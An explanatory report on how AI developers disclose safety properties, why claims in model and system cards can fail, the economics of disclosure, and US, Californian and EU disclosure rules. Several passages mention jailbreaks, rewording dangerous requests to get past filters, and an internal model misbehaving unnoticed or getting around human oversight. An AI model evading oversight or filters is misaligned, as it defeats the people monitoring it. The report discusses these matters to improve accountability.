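# Disclosure of AI safety properties and the gap between claimed and actual systems

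## What developers claim about their systems and how a claim can fail

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems publish information about the data used to build them, their test results, the requests they refuse, and who examined them before release. Customers, researchers and governments rely on this information because very few of them can inspect the systems. A claim is a statement by a developer or seller about an AI system that someone could in principle check. The gap is the difference between what a developer claims about a system and what is true of it, including what the developer does not disclose.

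Most of these systems are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text to produce text of their own, or products that companies build around them, such as chatbots and coding assistants. A claim can be true of the model but not of the product, or the reverse.

### The documents and their readers

The practice of publishing such statements in a fixed form owes much to two proposals from 2018. One, *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), drew on the electronics industry, where even the simplest component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and test results. It proposed that every dataset have a similar sheet explaining why its creators made it, what it contains, how they collected it and which uses suit it. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues worded the questions so that a yes or no would not be enough, and they did not want software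 to fill in the answers, since much of the point was to make the creators think.

Later that year Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed a counterpart for trained models, a one- or two-page record of the model's version, intended uses, test data, results and known limits. Researchers had recently found that commercial face-analysis products made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and such faults had been discovered only after the products were in use. Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for separate results for each group of people. Their sample card covered a program that detects smiles in photographs. The program was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it gave that label to people in other groups. The cards were intended for readers including engineers, policymakers, organisations choosing a model and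 the people affected by its decisions.

Neither group promised that the documents would be accurate. Gebru and colleagues wrote that they did not intend datasheets as "verification or proof" of a dataset's contents. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a model card's accuracy depends on its creator's integrity, and accepted that a developer might be unable to describe its training data in any detail, for example because the data are proprietary. Both formats still spread. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each, and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, adopted the model card.

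The documents have since multiplied, and a developer of a leading model now publishes most of the following.

| Document | What the developer puts in it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Uses, test results and limits of one model | Engineers who build on the model, researchers |
| System card | The same for the model together with the product around it, usually with safety tests and the reasons for release | Researchers, regulators, journalists, large customers |
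| Safety framework | A standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them | Regulators, researchers, investors |
| Training data summary | A public description of the data behind a model | Regulators, copyright holders, people whose data the company may have used |
| Marketing | What the product can do for a buyer | Users, business customers, investors |
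| Terms of service and usage policy | What users may do with the product, and what the company may do with their data | Users, business customers |

The system card has moved furthest from the two-page original. In *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, an independent comparison of eight release documents, Samadi (2026) reports that one 2025 card from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is 124 pages long. He argues that such a document now serves as a public justification for releasing the model, which demands more than a description. The justification usually relies on the company's safety framework, which sets the thresholds. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, count twelve leading companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

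Training data summaries are newer, and laws in California and the European Union now require them. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is a form with boxes for the company's Irish subsidiary, the exact model name and the date the model went on the European market. Digests such as OpenAI's safety overview of its model GPT-6 Astra and the summaries on Anthropic's Transparency Hub are for readers who will not open a long card, and both refer the reader to the full card. Samadi sees a risk in this layering. Google DeepMind stated in its short card for Gemini 3 Pro that the model had reached none of the company's critical capability levels, but put the definitions and reasoning in a separate report, so someone who reads only the card sees the conclusion without the reasoning behind it.

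Documents with the same name can also cover different things. According to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), xAI's documents for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack, Meta emphasised the environmental footprint of Llama 4, and OpenAI published the most extensive safety tests of the group for GPT-5. Products built on top of a model often have no card of their own. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026) summarises an index of 30 AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks such as shopping or filling in forms. Developers had published agent-specific system cards for only four of them. Leon Staufer, who led the index, says that much of an agent's behaviour comes from its planning, tools and memory, which a card for the underlying model does not cover. Marketing fills some of this gap. Perplexity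 advertises that its browser agent, Comet, can "work just like a human assistant", which barely counts as a claim because it is too vague for any test to refute.

### What the claims are about

Claims about training data range in length from a page to a sentence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 lists public internet text up to May 2025, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations of users who had opted in, and data Anthropic generated itself. It adds that the company's web crawler does not enter password-protected pages. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on the data, which says that they were diverse and that OpenAI filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Users can confirm little of either description by using the models. Shen, Liu and colleagues explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*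 (2026) that a model can memorise a passage and never reproduce it, and that no series of questions to the model will reveal whether people consented to the use of their data or what the data workers earned.

Claims about evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves, can be results or verdicts. "The model refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in this set" is a result, while "The model is safe enough to release" is a verdict. Vishwarupe and colleagues call verdicts normative claims, and they include any claim used to argue for release, for a model's position relative to a danger threshold, or for the adequacy of its protections. Anthropic made a normative claim when it stated that Opus 4.5 could not fully automate the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The model's benchmark results had roughly reached the level Anthropic had set in advance for ruling that capability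 out, so the company also relied on a survey of 18 employees who used the model heavily, none of whom thought it could do the job. Because Anthropic disclosed this evidence, readers can judge whether it supports the verdict.

Safeguards are the measures meant to prevent harm: refusal training, filters on questions and answers, and monitoring. A customer can test refusals by making requests the model should refuse, but cannot see the monitoring that OpenAI says it applies whenever an outside user's copy of Astra uses tools. Claims about the developer's own conduct are even harder to check because they concern people and procedures. For example, Anthropic says that one internal team reports on a model's dangerous capabilities, a second team criticises the report, and a designated officer and the chief executive decide. Checking this would require records or witnesses.

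Developers also imply that the model answering a request is the one the customer chose, a claim so basic that they rarely state it. A business that pays for a named model over the internet receives only text. The seller could serve a different model, or a cheaper version of the same one, under the advertised name. Researchers call this model substitution.

Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, measured how many safety claims an outsider could test. They extracted every safety claim on self-harm and mental health, on violent and harmful content, and on fairness from the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. An outsider could test 29 of the 56 claims by sending the model prompts and reading its replies. Most of the others concerned internal behaviour or tests that an outsider could not rerun. Two cards and three topics are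 a small sample, and the testable share might well be lower for topics such as security or training data.

### Five ways a claim can fail

Suppose that a company sells Tern, an invented chatbot, to pharmacies, which put it on their websites to answer questions about medicines.

The company tested Tern in English and Spanish and found that its advice on doses was wrong far more often in Spanish, but it put only the English results in the system card. Every sentence in the card is true, yet it will mislead a pharmacy with many Spanish-speaking customers. This is failure by omission, the hardest kind to establish, because no document covers everything and one must first decide what the reader was entitled to expect. Sometimes the whole document is missing. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), a paper on AI-made child sexual abuse material, reports an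 audit of 14 widely used image and video generators in which Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public model card at all. The paper also warns that missing documentation does not show that safeguards are missing. Midjourney, for example, may have filters that it has never described in a card.

Tern's card also contains the sentence "Extensive testing shows that Tern handles questions about overdoses safely." It does not give the number of questions, the graders or the meaning of "safely". The sentence may well be true, but a pharmacist cannot judge whether it is. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) describes the same weakness in the cards of models that anyone can download, where developers warn in general terms that a model may produce harmful content but omit the test method and the failures they observed.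 Vishwarupe and colleagues think developers provide less evidence as the stakes rise. They say a company that reports a refusal rate typically withholds the prompts and the instructions to graders, while one that reports that outside experts found no dangerous help with weapons almost never publishes the protocol or the reasons for its threshold. These are the judgements of a position paper, not measured rates. Developers can also have a good reason to withhold details, since a public list of questions about biological weapons would help an attacker. The paper proposes confidential review for such cases.

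A third statement in the card is already false when the card is published. The company writes that no customer conversations went into Tern's training, but an engineer had copied a folder of them into the training set without the card's drafter knowing. Anthropic made a similar error with Claude Opus 4.5. It first stated that it had trained the model only on the public training portion of ARC-AGI-1, a collection of visual puzzles. On 24 November 2025 it issued a correction, saying that it had shuffled the public training and test puzzles together and trained on a portion drawn from both. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with scores on a semi-private set that the model had not trained on. The correction matters because a high score on puzzles from the training data could come from memory as easily as from skill.

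In June the company measured that Tern refused 97 of 100 requests for ways around a prescription. In July it released a compressed copy, cheaper to run, that refuses 88. The card gives the June figure, which was correct for the laboratory version but never for the one on the pharmacies' websites. Real cards often warn of this kind of mismatch. As Samadi notes, OpenAI cautioned in its card for the model o1 that it had tested a near-final version and that the released one might perform differently. The mismatch can also make a system look less safe than it is. For dangerous capabilities, Anthropic often reports the highest score from any training-stage version of Opus 4.5, including versions without safety training, so those figures may exaggerate what the released model would do. OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, without the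 public service's extra filters, so an ordinary user gets more protection than the scores suggest.

Finally, the company states that a pharmacist reads every conversation that Tern flags, within a day. This was true at launch, but the following spring the company cut the pharmacist's post and did not update the statement. Unlike the June refusal rate, this claim was once accurate about the real product. Mitchell and colleagues gave an example of an outdated claim in 2018. The first version of a commercial program for detecting abusive comments performed badly on text with words such as "gay" and "lesbian", but the fifth version did much better, so a card for the first would have misled a user of the fifth. New evidence can also make a judgement out of date when the model itself has not changed. In its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic attributes one assessment to its increased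 uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Readers will often not notice when a claim goes out of date because, as Samadi found, few developers publish what they observe after release or what would make them revise a document.

### Why a gap does not prove deceit

The Tern example doesn't show whether anyone meant to mislead. The Spanish results might have arrived a week after the card was published, or a manager might have cut them from the draft. Perhaps nobody thought to repeat the refusal test on the compressed copy. The pharmacy is equally misinformed either way, so the gap is worth measuring even when the motive is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues also wrote of misleading results "whether intended or unintended".

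Some gaps come from ordinary error. OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Anthropic lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding facts on the web, from 86.81% to 86.57% after a better check flagged 11 problems that the model had solved in unintended ways. The model still solved eight of them on a rerun that ruled those ways out. This correction looks routine, since it was small and went against the company's own interest. These cases are known because both companies keep public change logs. A developer that never revises its cards would show no such errors, so the number of corrections depends on how open a developer is about its errors as well as how careless it is.

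Two correct figures for the same model can also differ. OpenAI warns that the figures for older models in the Astra card may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the figures it published at their launch. Vague wording can cause disagreement without anyone lying. If Tern's card promises review "within a day", the company may mean one working day and the pharmacy may understand 24 hours, so on a Friday evening they would expect the review at different times. Such wording can suit a company that would rather nobody checked its claims.

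Patterns across companies are stronger evidence than single cases, but they also need careful interpretation. Staufer says in the University of Cambridge summary that developers disclose much more about what their agents can do than about safety, which he calls a weaker form of "safety washing". Companies that want to look good would be expected to do this, but so would companies that need capability figures to sell their products and have never run the safety tests. Samadi found internal evidence missing from the public record at all four companies he studied, but he does not infer bad faith and points to commercial and security constraints. Establishing deceit would require showing, from internal test results, messages or employee testimony, what people at the company knew when they published.

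## What economics and food labelling teach about disclosure

Economists studied how buyers should interpret sellers' claims decades before AI developers published model cards. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* notes that most economic models of direct communication belong to one of two families. In one, buyers can verify whatever a seller tells them, so a seller can withhold facts but cannot lie. In the other, sellers can say anything without penalty, and buyers cannot check it. AI developers make both kinds of claims, since outsiders can test a refusal rate but cannot check an account of an internal review.

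### Silence when buyers can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the verifiable case with boxes of apples. A box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows how many. The seller may leave the label blank or keep it vague, but may not print anything false. If a label promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have printed seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, the buyer takes a blank label to mean an empty box. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by printing the true number. This holds even for a monopolist whose customers have never bought from it before.

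The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a seller would print the same label for a good product and a bad one. Buyers cannot tell which they are getting, so they offer a price between the two values. But the seller of the good product could get the full price by proving its quality, so it would never choose the shared label. Buyers can therefore infer that a product with that label is the bad one.

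Suppose that many companies sell pharmacy chatbots like the invented Tern. Their quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each company knows its own score and can prove it for free, and pharmacies pay $1 for each point of quality they expect. If no company discloses its score, pharmacies expect 50 and pay $50. A company with a score of 90 can get $90 by disclosing, so it does, and so does every other company above 50. The remaining companies now average 25, so pharmacies pay them only $25, and those between 25 and 50 disclose too. The price of an undisclosed product then falls to $12.50, then to $6.25, and eventually to zero, a process economists call unravelling.

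Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who knows several facts about his product and may conceal but not misstate them. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is bad, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything.

Proof usually costs something, though. Suppose a company must spend $10 to have its quality verified, and *t* is the quality at which disclosure and silence earn it the same amount. If it discloses, it keeps *t* − 10. If it stays silent, it receives the average quality of the silent companies, whose qualities range from 0 to *t*, so it gets *t*/2. Setting *t* − 10 = *t*/2 gives *t* = 20. Companies below 20 stay silent and receive $10 each, whereas a company with a quality of 16 would keep only $6 if it disclosed. The threshold in this example is always twice the cost, so at a cost of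 $50 no company gains by disclosing.

Grossman used his result to argue that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure is free and lying is impossible. He acknowledged that the result fails when disclosure is costly, and told readers to treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

### Claims that buyers cannot check

If pharmacies can't check quality, every company in the example will claim a quality of 100. Pharmacies learn nothing from these claims, so they expect average quality and pay $50 for each chatbot. The bad companies gain at the expense of the good ones, which may leave the market. Suppose that supplying a chatbot costs its seller four-fifths of what it is worth. At $50, a company with a quality above 62.5 loses money and leaves. The remaining companies average 31.25, so pharmacies now pay only $31.25, and every company above about 39 loses money too.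 This continues until there is no market left. George Akerlof described this problem, which economists call the lemons problem, in 1970 with used cars. In his model, as Milgrom summarises it, owners of good cars keep them if prices are too low.

Claims that nobody can verify still carry some information if the sender and receiver want nearly the same thing. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender and a receiver who must act on the sender's message. In equilibrium, the sender effectively divides the range of possible facts into bands and reveals only which band contains the truth. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one.

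A pharmacy example shows how coarse the bands can be. The pharmacy wants to send the chatbot a share of its customers' questions equal to the chatbot's quality, so 40% for a quality of 40. The seller always wants a share 10 points higher. If each side's loss grows with the square of the gap between the share it wants and the actual share, the pharmacy can learn at most whether quality is below or above 30. It then sends 15% of questions if quality is below 30 and 65% if it is above. A seller with a quality of exactly 30 would like 40%, which is 25 points from either share, so it has no reason to prefer one message to the other. Three bands would not work, because some sellers would claim a higher band than their own. If the seller wanted 25 extra points instead of 10, even two bands would not work. Words such as "safe" and "extensively tested" may work like these wide bands, at best ruling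 out the worst products without distinguishing among the rest.

Grossman proposed warranties for sellers who cannot easily prove their quality. A lawyer may be unable to show how skilled he is, but he can charge $1,000 if he loses and $10,000 if he wins. Tern's maker could likewise promise a pharmacy $100 for every wrong dose. Over 1,000 answers, the promise would cost the maker $1,000 at an error rate of 1% and $10,000 at 10%, so a seller that knows its product is poor will not want to match the offer. Grossman found it surprising that sellers did not use warranties more. A warranty must depend on an event that both sides can observe and the buyer cannot cause. A wrong dose might qualify, but a chatbot's help with a weapon would not if it came to light years later or never.

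### Why silence is harder to read in AI

Grossman allowed quality to include many characteristics, but assumed that all buyers would rank any two products in the same order. A pharmacy and a school may well rank two chatbots differently, so a missing figure that matters a great deal to one may not matter to the other. Some of the most serious risks also fall on people who are not customers. A customer who wants working code might pay just as much if the developer left its cyberattack tests out of its disclosures, in which case the developer would lose no money by omitting them.

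Disclosure is harder to interpret when a product has many characteristics. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only some of the available facts, and found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Suppose a developer has run 40 comparable tests and its launch page shows the best five, with scores from 88 to 96. A careful reader can infer that the other 35 scores were no higher than 88, but the model could still be good or very bad.

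Unravelling also requires buyers to be sure that the seller has the facts. The apple seller has counted the apples, but an AI developer may never have run the test. Milgrom's main result assumes that buyers can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested relaxing this assumption but did not pursue it. In the pharmacy example, suppose that half of the companies have never measured their quality and cannot prove that they haven't. Their average quality is 50. If disclosure is free, the price *p* that a silent company gets must equal the average quality of all silent companies, which are the untested ones and those that know they are below *p*. This gives *p* + *p*²/200 = 50, so the price is about $41, and every company that knows its quality is lower than that hides among the untested ones.

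Disclosure can also invite lawsuits. Shen and colleagues point out that a developer that complies fully with California's training-data law may expose itself to copyright or privacy claims, so it may rationally prefer the smaller risk of penalties for not complying. The cost of disclosure also varies between companies. Suppose that it is $10 for half of them and, for legal reasons, $50 for the other half. The price buyers pay for the product of a silent company then settles at about $36. A company with a quality of 80 and the high cost stays silent, as does one with a quality of 40 and the low cost, because disclosure would leave either with only $30. Buyers who treat silence as an admission of poor quality would be right about the second company but would badly underestimate the first.

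Grossman worried that the threat of lawsuits could make companies disclose too much. US securities law requires a company issuing stock to disclose every material fact, and buyers who lose money can sue over anything it left out. Issuers therefore disclose an enormous amount, some of it irrelevant, and investors may no longer be able to tell a good company from a bad one by reading the documents. Still, he saw a case for a legal duty to disclose when a product can go wrong in so many ways that buyers have no idea what to ask. His example was a house, but the same reasoning applies at least as well to an AI system.

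### The record of US nutrition labels

Advocates of AI transparency often ask for "nutrition facts" for AI. Disclosure should be easier for food, because a laboratory can measure what is in the packet and the label has a standard form. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed standard nutrition labels in 1973, and Congress passed a law in 1990 to give consumers uniform and accurate figures. But GAO's *Nutrition Labeling* (1994), a report by Congress's auditors, warned that the FDA and the Department of Agriculture would send relatively few products to a laboratory, and that their visual reviews of labels would not verify the nutrient values. Companies also had some freedom in how they determined those values.

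In random samples the same year, the FDA found that labels on 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, a figure Shen and colleagues take from the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling. Laboratories struggled to agree on a standard way to measure vitamin A, so some labels may have been more accurate than they appeared. The percentage also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Even so, it is a poor result for a number that any laboratory could check. Both agencies later gave up random sampling.

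Court action was rare too. The FDA won only two injunctions over misleading labels from 1998 to 2008, although it oversees federal labelling rules for 80% of foods, according to GAO's *Food Labeling* (2008). The agency can ask a manufacturer to correct a label without going to court, so the number of corrections was probably higher. But a company that ignored such a request had little reason to expect the FDA to take it to court.

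Heinzerling (2014), in *The Varieties and Limits of Transparency in U.S. Food Law*, counts dozens of federal statutes that restrict or require statements about food, but she considers food law much too weak. The Regulatory Review's *Bringing Transparency Back to U.S. Food Law* (2015) lists her reasons: scarce resources, differences in culture between the agencies, and the disproportionate influence of food producers. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture review labels by different procedures and define some claims differently, while the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising. One former FDA commissioner wrote that reading a label took a scholar's skill at interpreting texts.

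Private lawsuits have done little to fill the gap. Federal law gives consumers no right to sue over a misleading food label, and suits under state law are expensive. Competitors can sue, and the juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over its claims about pomegranate juice. But POM was not a neutral defender of accurate marketing, as the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company's own claims that pomegranates prevent disease.

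Shen and colleagues use the term "enforcement gap" for the difference between what a law requires companies to disclose and the means of ensuring that they disclose it accurately. If a company gains $30 by exaggerating and has a one in a hundred chance of being caught, a fine deters it only if the fine exceeds $3,000. California's training-data law relies on penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. At the same odds, the maximum penalty for one violation has an expected cost of $25, which is less than the $30 gain.

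A claim that nobody checks is unverifiable in practice, even if a laboratory could settle it. Shen and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in AI. They note that the food agencies employ many scientists and still found verification too costly, while government agencies have few AI experts. Outside audits are one way to make more claims checkable. Weak enforcement is also partly a choice, since Shen and colleagues see signs that Mexico enforces its food-labelling rules more strictly.

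### Whether readers use what they are given

An accurate disclosure can still change nothing. Shen and colleagues call this the impact gap, or the outcome gap, and draw on two earlier studies of disclosure laws. Archon Fung and colleagues examined 18 such policies and found that they were frequently ineffective or counterproductive, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. They think a policy works when the information changes what readers do, and this changes what the disclosing companies do in the intended direction. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are more pessimistic. They argue that most people find the large amount of mandated information neither comprehensible nor useful. Federal home loans in the United States come with 50 different disclosure forms, which overwhelm borrowers and have not curbed predatory lending.

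This evidence comes largely from outside AI and may not fully apply to model cards, whose readers include engineers and regulators who read them for work. Ordinary customers are probably more like the borrowers. Milgrom's model allowed an outcome in which buyers ignore every report, so the salesman makes only empty ones. He set it aside as unnatural because he thought a buyer was unlikely to ignore precise information. That outcome seems more plausible when the information is somewhere in a document of more than a hundred pages.

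Shen and colleagues would therefore design disclosure rules to serve journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn a complicated document into advice. This seems sensible, and buyers could follow a sceptic's advice without becoming sceptics themselves. But buyers also need a better product to switch to. If every capable model was trained on as much of the internet as its developer could collect, a customer who objects to that practice has no capable alternative.

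Some labels have changed products. The best-known case is trans fat, which US nutrition labels had to list from 2006. Many manufacturers removed it from their recipes. Restaurant bans in some cities began in the same period, so the label may not have been the only cause, but shoppers had a single number to look for and manufacturers had other fats to use. By contrast, when labels had to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because companies were less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. This left people with the allergy fewer foods to choose from.

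Shen and colleagues expect AI developers to find similar ways around a disclosure rule. A developer could comply without changing its data by listing thousands of sources in no useful order, or by writing "publicly available online content".

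## What developers should disclose and what the law now requires

Almost nobody can use a developer's disclosure that its training data is "publicly available online content." How much a disclosure needs to contain depends on the question its reader wants to answer. Researchers have proposed minimum contents for disclosures about training data, test results and safeguards, and explained why readers need each item. The laws in California and the European Union, and the one that takes effect in New York in January 2027, mostly require less.

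### Training data

Shen and colleagues sort data disclosures into five levels, according to what an outsider receives.

| Level | What the outsider receives | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset information | Size, sources, cleaning, and whether the data include personal or copyrighted material | Did the developer use personal data at all? |
| Supply chain information | Who collected, licensed and labelled the data, and on what terms | Did the developer license the books it used? |
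| Membership access | A yes or no on whether the data include a particular document | Did the developer use my novel? |
| Subset access | A sample of the data, or the instructions used to generate artificial data | What did the examples look like? |
| Full access | All the data used to train and test the model | Do the data represent the people who will use the model? |

Shen and colleagues use the term "specification gap" for the difference between the goal of a disclosure rule and the disclosures needed to reach it. For example, suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained a chatbot on her book. California's training-data law, AB 2013, requires the company to state whether its datasets include anything protected by copyright, trademark or patent. But copyright exists from the moment someone creates a work, so any company that has collected text from much of the web can answer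 yes. Google's notice that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright" would be true whether or not they included her novel. To find out, she needs membership access, but Shen and colleagues found that no current policy requires it.

Even a yes-or-no answer could mislead her. If the company searches its data for exact phrases from the novel, it will miss a paraphrase or a translation. Only someone with access to the data could check the company's answer. If the courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, she could learn that the company used her novel and still have no claim.

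An employer that wants to know whether a hiring tool's training data represent its applicants would need full access to the data or a large random sample, and no current rule requires either. Even then, the employer might not learn much about whether the tool is biased, because a developer can correct for unbalanced data during training. Shen and colleagues conclude that representative data are neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. An accurate description of the data is enough for simpler purposes, such as avoiding products trained on personal data.

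AB 2013 became vaguer as it went through the legislature. Industry groups objected that its terms were unclear and that it gave trade secrets too little protection, and a committee reduced the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary". The Senate later let developers give the number of data points in general ranges. At least part of the specification gap therefore came from compromises made to pass the law.

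The final text lists twelve topics that developers must cover, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces from a court order. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, how the data serve the system's purpose, the number and types of data points, intellectual property, and whether the developers bought or licensed the data. The rest are personal information, aggregate consumer information, data cleaning, when the data were collected, when they were first used, and any use of synthetic (machine-generated) data. The law applies retroactively to models released since 2022, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. It exempts systems used solely for security, flying aircraft or national defence.

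California doesn't prescribe a format for the summary, so two companies can both claim to comply with documents that readers can't easily compare. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to summarize their training content publicly, using a template that the European Commission issued in July 2025, and to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. For data collected from the web, the template requires a list of the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. The list could help a newspaper with a large website, but a novelist whose book was copied from a small website may not find that site listed.

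### Test results

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed proposal for reporting tests. It has 28 criteria and covers benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions, about chemical and biological weapons. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. They think the standard would be fairly simple to extend to other dangers, such as cyberattacks.

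Suppose a system card reports that a model scored 55% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and that the developer therefore considers it safe to release. Readers first need to know which version was tested. An early version may be less capable than the released one, so STREAM requires the developer to state whether the two were identical and, for full credit, to estimate the difference if they were not.

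They also need to know how hard the developer tried to get a good score, which researchers call elicitation. A model may do much better with web search, more time or several attempts. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a model scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with better supporting software, a larger budget and the best of five answers. A developer that reported only the first figure would understate what a determined user could get from the model. The report should describe the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing limits.

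The number of questions also matters. If the model answered 22 of 40 correctly, its score is 55%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 70%. With 550 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval runs from about 52% to 58%. If the developer had decided that a score of 60% would be worrying, the longer test would give some reassurance, but the shorter one would give very little. STREAM requires both the number of questions and a measure of uncertainty.

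Readers need a human baseline to interpret a model's score. A model score of 55% is alarming if biology students score 30% on the test, but not if they score 80%. Because "expert" can mean almost anything, the developer should disclose the number of people tested, their qualifications, how it recruited them and whether they took the same test as the model.

Finally, the developer should say what result would have changed its decision, preferably before running the test. Otherwise it can treat any score as reassuring, taking a low one as proof that the model is weak and a high one as a sign that the test was too easy. In another of STREAM's invented examples, a developer states in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level skill, and that a higher one would require more tests. STREAM also asks developers to report how much time staff had to interpret the results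 before release, and whether they disagreed.

STREAM assesses only how well developers report their tests. A developer could get full marks for describing a useless test well, though the description would let readers see that the test was useless. A follow-up paper, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), applies STREAM to three model reports that predate it.

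STREAM also requires developers to say which safeguards were active during each test. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) go further in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, arguing that developers should report results both before and after adding safeguards. The results before show what a criminal could do if the safeguards failed, and the results after show whether the safeguards work.

Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models that are now old. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry with questions harmless enough to get past the filters. They then reworded the questions as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the harmless questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have rated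 them about equally dangerous. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only 45% of the harmless questions correctly, so a user who bypassed its safeguards would probably gain less than one who bypassed o1's. The researchers describe this as a proof of concept, and their cut-offs for "high" risk were arbitrary.

Testing a model without safeguards does not always show the worst case. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them in two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests. They suggest that training a model not to refuse may make it less capable, which is another reason to publish both scores.

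The law requires far less detail. California's SB 53 covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. When a large developer releases one, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act specifies how many questions developers must ask in an assessment or whether they must remove the safeguards first. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires more detail, but only from companies that sign it. Other developers must show compliance with the AI Act in another way.

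### Safeguards and models used inside the company

Developers who describe a safeguard should state what it covers and how hard they tried to defeat it. "The model refuses dangerous requests" could refer to a refusal trained into the model or to a filter on the company's own website, which would not apply when a business connects to the model directly. A refusal rate from 100 plainly worded requests is also little evidence that the safeguard would stop someone prepared to spend a week finding a way around it. STREAM therefore asks developers to list their safeguards and describe how they tried to bypass them and how rigorously, for example in hours of work. A developer that made no attempt should explain why.

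Developers usually make these disclosures when they release a model publicly, but staff may have been using it for weeks or months by then. Anthropic made an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally on 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons to worry about this period. The model may be more capable than anything on sale and have access to the company's code and security systems, and few outsiders have examined it. Some staff may also use versions without the usual refusals.

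Delaney and colleagues propose that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. The report would assess the means, motive and opportunity behind two dangers: a model misbehaving on its own, and an employee misusing or stealing it. A model's means are its abilities, including any ability to reason without revealing its reasoning. Evidence about its motive comes from past misbehaviour and from staged situations in which it appears to have a chance to misbehave unnoticed. Its opportunity depends on its permissions and on how the developer monitors it. For employees, the developer would report how much more harm the internal model makes possible than public models do, how the developer vets staff, and how many people have each level of access.

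In this account, harm requires all three factors. A developer could therefore argue that a very capable model is safe because it has little opportunity to do damage. To assess that argument, readers would need good evidence about permissions and monitoring rather than more capability tests.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have nearly identical text on internal use. Both require a large developer to publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. The developer must also report on these risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework, so a company that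 promised very little and kept its promise could comply.

It is less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally. The Code of Practice comes closer to covering them, because it counts the developer's own use of a model as use. Signatories must tell the EU's AI Office how they have used a model, including to develop or oversee other models, and must protect against insiders who might steal the model.

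### Dates and penalties

| Law | Who must comply | Start date | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI available to Californians | 1 January 2026 | None of its own; $2,500 per violation under the state's Unfair Competition Law |
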